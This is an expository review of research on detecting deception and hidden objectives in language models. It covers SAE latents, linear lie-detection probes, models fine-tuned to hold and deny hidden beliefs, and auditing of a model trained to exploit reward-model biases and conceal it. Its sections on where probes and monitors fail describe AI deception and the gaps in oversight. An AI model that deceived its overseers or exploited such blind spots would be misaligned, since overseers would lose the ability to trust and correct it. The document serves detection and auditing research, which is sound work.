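The latents may track talk about deception rather than the act of deceiving. In ordinary text, the passages that give a latent a label such as "deception and betrayal" are probably mostly about deception, such as a news report on a fraud or the plot of a spy novel. A speech that declares "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception. A latent could have perfect recall for talk about deception and still be silent whenever the model deceives someone. The banana result fits this explanation because the feature and the test there both concern a topic.

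The game's prompt can be used to check whether a latent tracks talk about deception, because it includes the phrase "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and a law against deceptive speeches. Such a latent should fire on those words, even if it is silent on the model's reply. If it is silent on both, it fails to detect even talk about deception, so the distinction between mentioning deception and deceiving does not explain the result. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report activations for the prompt and the reply separately.

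A stricter test would keep the reply's wording fixed and change whether it is true. A researcher could assign the model either role and have it claim either role, which gives two lies and two truths. A latent for lying should fire on both lies and neither truth. One that fires whenever the model is the Fascist Leader tracks the role, and one that fires on the word "Fascist" tracks the topic.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with unlabelled latents, on 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of activity separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused, but the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that executes a trade naturally contains more text of that sort, so this looks like another case of latents tracking the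 subject matter. DeLeeuw and colleagues also sorted responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about trading.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, and their test covered the distinction between mentioning and doing. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, which disguise the request or pressure the model to comply. Some of the harmless requests quoted a harmful one, for example to ask how many words it contained or to have it put in capitals. The team kept several jailbreaks and harmless rewordings out of the training data to see whether each method would generalise to new kinds.

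A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. With an AUROC this high, recall must be at least 90% at a false positive rate of 1% on the same examples, since any lower recall at that point would put the AUROC below 0.999.

Single SAE latents did much worse and could not fit the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 latents did well on them and on new examples of the same kinds, but fell behind the linear probe on the new kinds. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. Some of the information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the full activations when the test data resembled the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds.

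So the model's activations distinguished a harmful request from a quotation of one, although no single latent did so reliably. The probe's success was partly due to the SAEs. One of the latents that best separated an early version of the data responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect questions.

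Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of concepts than harmful intent in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results when the method was chosen by its score on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary probes.

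Monitoring should therefore start with a probe when a concept has good labelled examples. The one advantage of latents is that a researcher can look through them for things nobody thought to label.

### Linear probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), applied the same tool to lying. They trained the probe on the beginnings of simple factual statements, placed after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement was worded the same under both instructions, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising statements about deception. They scored each response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across their test sets. They reported that the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

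The top of that AUROC range is much more reassuring than the bottom. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 could in principle catch nothing at a false positive rate of 1%, so the catch rate has to be measured directly at the chosen threshold.

That measurement depended heavily on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe classifies whole responses by their average score. When they set the threshold from whole responses instead, the catch rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. By the odds rule, silence would multiply the odds of a lie by about 0.04 at the original rate, which is strong evidence of honesty, but by about 0.27 at the corrected rate, which is weak evidence. If a response had a 50% chance of being a lie, silence would reduce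 that chance to 4% at the original rate and 21% at the corrected rate.

Even so, these probes appear to have done far better than the labelled latents did in the Secret Agenda game. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which developed the probes, also tried SAE probes for deception and found that linear probes worked better.

### What a deception probe may be tracking

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets and concludes that they detect intent rather than patterns specific to the content. But a probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive might instead detect that the model is following an unusual instruction or is about to write something improbable.

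von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for such confusions. They first had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to flag these answers, especially when the true and the false answer both followed the same character description. In that condition, a probe could no longer succeed by recognising which description came first.

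Three further tests each set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- *A character's belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but who has no instruction to say so.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appears in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones.

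Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The compliance test matters most for interpreting a probe's silence, because a probe that has learned to detect disobedience will be silent on a lie that the prompt asked for, such as when a model follows instructions to lie "ruthlessly to win".

Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by improving the training data. They trained a linear probe on elementary facts and added answers that conflict with the instructions, so that truth and compliance no longer went together. The new probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the others. Its results still depend on treating a character's false statements as lies, which is reasonable for a monitor meant to protect users from false information but harder to defend as an account of what the model is doing.

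### Models trained to lie

A model that hides an objective it acquired in training would be lying without being told to in the prompt. To study this case, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but answers that it does not.

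The researchers compared detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. Their measure was balanced accuracy, *B*, the average of recall and the true negative rate. Recall minus the false positive rate equals 2*B* − 1, so silence multiplies the odds of a lie by

$$1 - \frac{2B-1}{1-\text{false positive rate}}$$

The last two columns below come from this formula with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds to give that rate on ordinary chat. The results are approximate because the balanced accuracies are medians.

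| Detector | *B*, prompted lies | *B*, trained lies | Silence multiplies odds by (prompted) | Silence multiplies odds by (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

On the trained lies, silence from the first two detectors is almost no evidence against lying. A higher false positive rate would barely change this, since at 20% the figure for the first probe would still be 0.95. That probe's AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so a different threshold would recover some of the loss, but choosing it would require labelled lies of the same kind.

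The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt rather than fine-tuning made a model hide the user's gender, the first probe was still close to chance, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The first probe evidently does not work on this style of lying, whereas fine-tuning seems to weaken the second. Training the first probe on more varied examples of deception did not improve its median score on prompted lies.

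A language model that read the subject's chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that model because Cooney and colleagues had dropped training examples in which the reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief.

These results fall well short of what a safety argument would need. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model believes it has a certain hidden goal, and wants to be 95% confident that it does not. The detector not firing would have to multiply the odds that the model holds this belief by about 0.05, which requires a recall of roughly 95% on that kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims, though a detector that provides some evidence could still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

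### Why trustworthy examples are scarce

All these recall figures assume that the test cases are real lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and describe three ways an apparent example can be something else.

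A false statement may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a fixed response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. The statement may also be role-play. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent concealing a security breach from the President, the model assured him that everything was safe, but added stage directions around its words, as if writing fiction. Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that the researchers think it believed the claim, in which case it was not lying.

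Labelling mistakes make a recall figure hard to interpret. Suppose 100 responses are labelled as deceptive, but 40 are actually role-play. One detector catches all 60 genuine cases and none of the role-play. Another catches all the role-play and 20 of the genuine cases. Both have a measured recall of 60%, but on genuine deception the first has a recall of 100% and the second 33%. Errors on this scale do occur. In one widely used set of supposed lies, the results of Cooney and colleagues' automated check conflicted with the labels on 34% of the answers marked as lies, often because the answer key was doubtful.

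The same objection applies to the Secret Agenda game. Bluffing is part of the game and the prompt instructs the model to win, so a detector of strategic deception might correctly stay inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction prevents them from making any claim about spontaneous deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem. Testing for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intent, makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Labels taken from the chain of thought are fairly trustworthy when the model writes out a plan to deceive, but a response is wrongly labelled honest if the model doesn't write its plan down. Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model, as Cooney and colleagues did, but they must then check that the model holds it. Smith, Chughtai and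 Nanda are more hopeful about agents that take actions, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

Deception may also have no single internal representation for a detector to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program need not represent the concept "discovered attack", because each instance can result separately from the search. The authors do not think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a shared internal cause. If deception were like this, a detector could have high recall on every kind of lie tested so far and still miss the next kind.

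### Features that led auditors to a hidden objective

Labelled features have a better record as a source of leads. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, using methods that included SAE features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, so the objective was probably more than a set of memorised responses.

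This use of features depends very little on recall. A feature that fires on unexpected text suggests a hypothesis, which the auditor can check against the training data or the model's behaviour. If a relevant feature stays silent, the auditor may still reach the same finding through another feature or another method. A false lead only wastes time. But a team that had searched the features, found nothing suspicious and declared the model safe would have relied on every relevant feature firing. The game is also weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared, because ordinary semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, proved a good alternative.

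### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools replace the fixed list of labels with free text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Neither tool requires a concept to have its own latent, which removes one cause of missed concepts.

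Negative results are still hard to interpret with either method, however. If an oracle answers "no" when someone asks whether the model is lying, how much that answer tells us depends on how often the oracle says "yes" to real lies, and measuring this requires the same scarce examples. A free description, if short, can mention only a few of the concepts in an activation. If training rewards accurate reconstruction, the description will seldom include a concept that contributes little to the activation, much as an SAE may not learn a latent for a rare concept. A fluent model might also describe things that the activation does not contain.

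To measure how often descriptions of activations omit a concept, one could take activations in which a good probe detects the concept and count how many of their descriptions mention it. Cooney and colleagues accept that SAE features and activation oracles could in principle reveal beliefs that a model never expresses, but they judge that reliable and general evidence is hard to get in practice.

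### Proving a negative

One well-tested example can show that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, but to show that it contains none, researchers would need to know how much their search could have missed. The reconstruction errors of SAEs and the scores from causal scrubbing suggest that a search could miss a lot.

Developers could try running only the part of the model that people understand. If an SAE's reconstruction kept 99.9% of a model's abilities, they could replace the original activations with the reconstruction and discard whatever was hidden in the remainder. But the reconstruction could still carry information that no label describes, either in mislabeled latents or in the exact strengths of correctly labeled ones. Many individually harmless latents could also combine into something harmful.

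Behavioural tests have the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them to interpretability. A model can behave well in every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions to a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to exploit reward models. It said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one. The version of Llama without this training also said it had a hidden objective.

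Combining methods can help if they miss different things. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 70% and very few false positives. If their misses are independent, silence from both multiplies the odds of a lie by about 0.09, which is strong evidence of honesty. If the second detector misses every lie that the first one misses, the figure stays at 0.3. Two probes trained on the same instructed lies are likely to miss mostly the same lies. A probe and a test of the model's actions are more likely to miss different lies, which a researcher can check by measuring each one's recall on the lies the other missed.

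## What evidence different claims require

If a detector misses few lies in testing, its failure to flag a response is evidence that the response is not a lie. Researchers often want to make stronger claims, such as that a model does not represent a concept or that its answer did not depend on one. Several recent papers propose standards for what evidence different claims require.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

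Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Their example is a model that refuses some requests. In the table, *h* is the activation at some layer, *y* is whether the model refuses, and "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ instead of only observing it.

| Rung | Question about refusal | Formal version | What a positive answer supports |
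|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | $P(y \mid h) \neq P(y)$ | A classifier can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h=\tilde{h})) \neq P(y)$ | Intervening here changes refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = \text{refusal}$ | This change would have caused a refusal in that run |

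Evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one. For example, a probe may predict a model's refusals perfectly even if changing the activations it reads would not affect the answer, because an earlier layer could produce both the activations and the refusal.

Inferring from an inactive feature that a concept is absent from a text requires the least evidence. It requires good evidence about the feature's recall, but no intervention. Claiming that the model is not using the concept requires stronger evidence.

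Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 code 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers claim more than their methods support. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method. Much of this result depends on the coding guide, which treats "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use them to mean only that a probe can read the information. Hedges such as "may encode" also did not lower a claim's rung. Excluding the mismatches that depended only on conventional wording lowers the figure to 47%.

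### Is necessity a counterfactual claim?

Researchers usually report the effect of an ablation as an average over many prompts, whereas a claim that a component is necessary can mean that the model would have answered one particular prompt differently without it. Joshi and colleagues are right to separate the two. Suppose ablating a feature turns 100 refusals into compliant answers and 100 compliant answers into refusals. The refusal rate does not change, even though the feature was necessary for the model's original answer to each of the 200 prompts.

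They also hold that a claim about a single prompt needs a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and which outside factors stay fixed. Pearl's method for such claims has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the outside factors from what happened.
2. *Action*: change the variable of interest.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome with the outside factors unchanged.

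On their account, standard activation patching performs only the action, and counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable.

This is too strict for most ablation experiments. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient two treatments under identical conditions. McGrath and colleagues treat a language model as a causal model whose only outside variable is its input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine a network's activations and output. The researcher already has the prompt and the weights, so the abduction step requires no inference. Running the prompt again with the component ablated gives the counterfactual answer directly. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also carries out all three steps on an unchanged network, by altering the input and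 letting the effects propagate.

Which rung a method belongs on is also unsettled. Joshi and colleagues put causal scrubbing on the counterfactual rung in their coding guide, but elsewhere cite it among methods that give interventional evidence. They leave the question of when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual test for future research.

Their stricter requirement does matter when a model picks its words at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling as adding random noise to each logit and choosing the largest total. It infers noise that fits the observed text, then reuses that noise after the intervention. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time normally and 40% after an ablation. With fresh noise for each run, the two answers differ 52% of the time, but they would differ 48% of the time even if the ablation did nothing. With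 shared noise, they differ 20% of the time, always because the ablation removed a refusal. Studies that compare logits avoid this problem.

To rerun a prompt without a component, the researcher has to choose a replacement value and decide whether later components may change in response. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the total effect, which includes those changes, from the direct effect, which counts only the component's own path to the output. If a backup component compensates, the total effect can be near zero while the direct effect is large. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several are present and each would be enough to produce the effect.

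### Grading the evidence for each claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it is meant to support. This is a condensed version of their table.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes a feature | Selected activating examples | The label predicts activation on new texts, with and without the concept | It also survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
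| A feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Predictions hold up on other kinds of data and are well calibrated, with checks for confounding and data leakage |
| A feature plays a role in a mechanism | Features active together, or a change in behaviour without controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Matched changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
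| A feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Fair comparison with other methods, and tests of robustness and persistence |

The grades apply to individual claims rather than whole papers, so one feature can have strong evidence for control but weak evidence for a role in the mechanism.

The table has no row for absence. The row on prediction comes closest, since treating an inactive feature as evidence means predicting that the concept is absent. But good predictions on new data are not enough, so a standard for absence has to specify recall. The invented feature from earlier is right on 99.3% of all passages because the concept is rare, even though its recall is 28.5%.

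### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. When several explanations fit equally well, more evidence of the same kind will not show which is correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A network's input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone proposes a circuit as the explanation and sets every unit outside it to zero.

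| Input | Unit set by hand | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | A = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits fit perfectly. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify a single circuit, because two are equally small. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

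The same applies to labels. A few passages about tulips could show whether a feature tracks flowers or only roses, which another 1,000 passages about roses would not. Joshi and colleagues make the general point using the example of sentiment and topic, which a researcher can tell apart only with texts where one changes without the other.

Low reconstruction error does not uniquely determine an SAE's latents either. Joshi and colleagues point out that one could mix the latents with any invertible function, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get the same reconstruction. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but it can favour one that a human would not choose, as happens in absorption.

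### Do papers state their assumptions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that authors should state what must be true for their evidence to support their claim. For example, a claim that patching has found the model's mechanism assumes that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. Claims about individual SAE latents often assume that the SAE has recovered the model's own features. The paper cites Leask and others, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one, which counts against that assumption.

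To check whether papers disclose such assumptions, coders recorded whether each abstract makes a causal claim, whether the paper states its assumptions, and whether it tests any of them. They also recorded whether the paper offers a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of stated assumptions.

| Sample | What the coders read | Coders | Papers with a section on assumptions | Papers that substitute a metric |
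|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers | Abstracts and main texts | 1 | 0 | 5, and 3 more in part |
| 30 papers | Abstracts and publication details | 2 | 0 | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved |
| 20 of the 30 papers | Abstracts | 1 (an author) | 0 | 16 |

The zeros for the two larger samples are weak evidence because only the abstracts were read, and an abstract doesn't show which sections the main text contains. The remaining ten papers were chosen by hand and read by one person. Six discussed some of their assumptions, and three included a partial sensitivity analysis.

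Agreement between the two coders of the 30 papers was also low. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions and 0.43 for substituting a metric. Lin and Liu take the disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but vague coding rules would have the same effect. The audit is reasonable evidence that dedicated sections on assumptions are uncommon, but weak evidence about how often authors overlook their assumptions.

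Their proposed remedy takes little work and does not depend on the exact counts. Researchers would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, then list the assumptions in the main text. For each important assumption, they would test it, stress it, or say what finding would count against it, and explain what follows if it fails. For a claim of absence, the most important assumption is that the test cases resemble the cases in which someone will treat the feature's inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

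### Dead salmons and lucky latents

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 1,000 tests of effects that don't exist will produce about 50 false positives. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

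Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result in a version of BERT with random weights. They tested whether many directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment, positive or negative, of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations passed the significance threshold without correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect a correction to remove these. A correction would not remove correlations that reflect real information about the input, which random networks also carry, as the SAEs trained on random models showed. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT scored well above chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies with random weights.

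The same mistake is easy to make with SAEs because they have so many latents. Suppose 1,000 latents each detect half of all cases of a concept, and a researcher tests them on the same ten cases. By luck, about one of the latents will fire on all ten. If the researcher picks that latent and reports its recall on those cases, the figure will be 100%, although its true recall is 50%. Choosing the latent on one set of cases and measuring its recall on another avoids this error.

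Stopping as soon as the results look good also biases them. Asiaee explains that ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, and offers alternatives that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest alternative gives much wider intervals. With 300 tests, its 95% interval extends about 16 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with about 8 for a general-purpose interval that doesn't allow continuous checking. In Asiaee's experiments, a method that adapts to the variance in the results cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

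### A procedure for claims of absence

These standards suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to treat a feature's silence as evidence that a concept is absent.

1. *Define the concept and the unit.* Write down what counts as a case, whether the unit is a token, a passage or a conversation, and what threshold counts as firing. Decide whether the claim concerns the text, the model's activations or the model's use of the concept.
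2. *Draw independent positives.* Collect cases of the concept without looking at the feature, from the kind of text on which someone will rely on it.
3. *Measure recall with an interval.* Use cases that played no part in choosing the feature, its label or its threshold. Measure the false positive rate on texts without the concept.
4. *Compare with a probe.* Train a probe on separate labelled examples and run it on the same test cases. If it has much better recall at an acceptable false positive rate, use it as the monitor instead.
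5. *Inspect the misses.* Check whether each is a labelling mistake, a case outside what the feature really tracks, or a case that another latent has absorbed. Any resulting change to the feature, label or threshold calls for a fresh test set.
6. *Intervene on the silent inputs.* Replace the whole activation with one from a matched text without the concept, or erase the concept from it, and see whether the answer changes.
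7. *Repeat on a second distribution.* Use text that differs in topic, style or language, and report the two recall figures separately.

A claim about the text does not need the intervention. A claim that the activations lack the concept depends heavily on the probe, whose recall also has to be high. A claim that the model does not use the concept needs the intervention too, and a null result should come with a positive control, a case where the same intervention does change the answer.

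### How many cases are enough?

If a feature misses a fraction *m* of all cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 cases, the limit on the miss rate is about 1%. Misses raise the limit, as the table shows. The last column gives the probability that the concept is present when the feature doesn't activate, assuming a prior probability of 50%, a miss rate at its limit, and very rare false positives.

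| Misses in 300 cases | Upper limit on the miss rate | Probability of the concept after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 21 | 9.9% | 9.0% |

A feature can miss 21 of 300 cases where the concept is present and still have a recall reliably above 90%, the level at which its failure to activate becomes strong evidence that the concept is absent.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are ten paraphrases each of 30 texts, and the feature responds the same way to all paraphrases of a text, there are only 30 independent cases and the limit is 9.5%.

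The limit also holds only for the distribution the test cases came from. Suppose a tenth of the lies in real use are of a kind absent from the test set, and the feature misses every lie of that kind. Even if it misses only 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is 10.9%, and the feature not activating is no evidence that the new kind of lie is absent.

If a concept appears in one passage in 10,000, a random search has to cover about three million passages to find 300 positive examples. For deception, confirming that the examples are genuine is harder than finding them.

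### The pragmatic objection

Many researchers would say that these standards address the wrong question. In December 2025, Nanda and others argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, such as safer models, and judge methods by how well the methods perform on those tasks.

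There are good reasons to judge methods by how useful they are. Low reconstruction error, high sparsity and good label scores are weak evidence that a method helps anyone. A practical comparison on 113 datasets showed that SAE probes seldom improve on ordinary ones, and it did so without relying on a theory of causation. Someone who has to catch harmful requests needs to know how many a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If a probe catches 99% of them on realistic traffic, proving that it reads the model's own concept of harm would not raise that number. And if no current method can show that an explanation is unique, requiring uniqueness doesn't help researchers choose between existing methods.

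Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to SAE probes that did worse when the test text differed from the training text. This is a good reason to test on a second distribution, but a pragmatist can do that without identifying any mechanism.

Identifiability guarantees also rest on assumptions about the data. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that provably recovers the concepts that vary between them, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder will not separate them. Researchers therefore have to check whether the data vary enough, much as a pragmatist has to check whether a test set is representative.

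For claims of absence, the pragmatic view is mostly right when researchers can sample the cases that matter, because they can then measure recall, which is a form of task performance. The view is less useful when nobody can collect such cases, for example lies of a kind that no model has yet told. A good understanding of the mechanism could in principle support a claim about those cases, but current methods do not provide that understanding.

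Méloux and colleagues share the pragmatic aim but add that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it lacks a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a suitable baseline. Adding these need not take much computation. If a method scores better on the real model than on all of 20 randomised versions, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Another defence of SAEs is that classification was never their main purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable set of features helps people discover things they hadn't thought to look for. A latent that fires on only 5% of cases of an unexpected concept still has a 99.4% chance of firing at least once in 100 independent cases, and one clear example may be enough to start an investigation. Méloux and colleagues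 explicitly exempt exploratory work from their standards because it aims to generate hypotheses.

This defence does not apply to an auditor's report that a search of the features turned up nothing suspicious. The reliability of such a report depends on the recall of the whole search. One could estimate that recall by training known objectives into models and counting how often auditors find them. In the auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku, three of the four teams found the objective. Even if all four had used the same methods, that result would show with 95% confidence only that such a search succeeds more than about 25% of the time.
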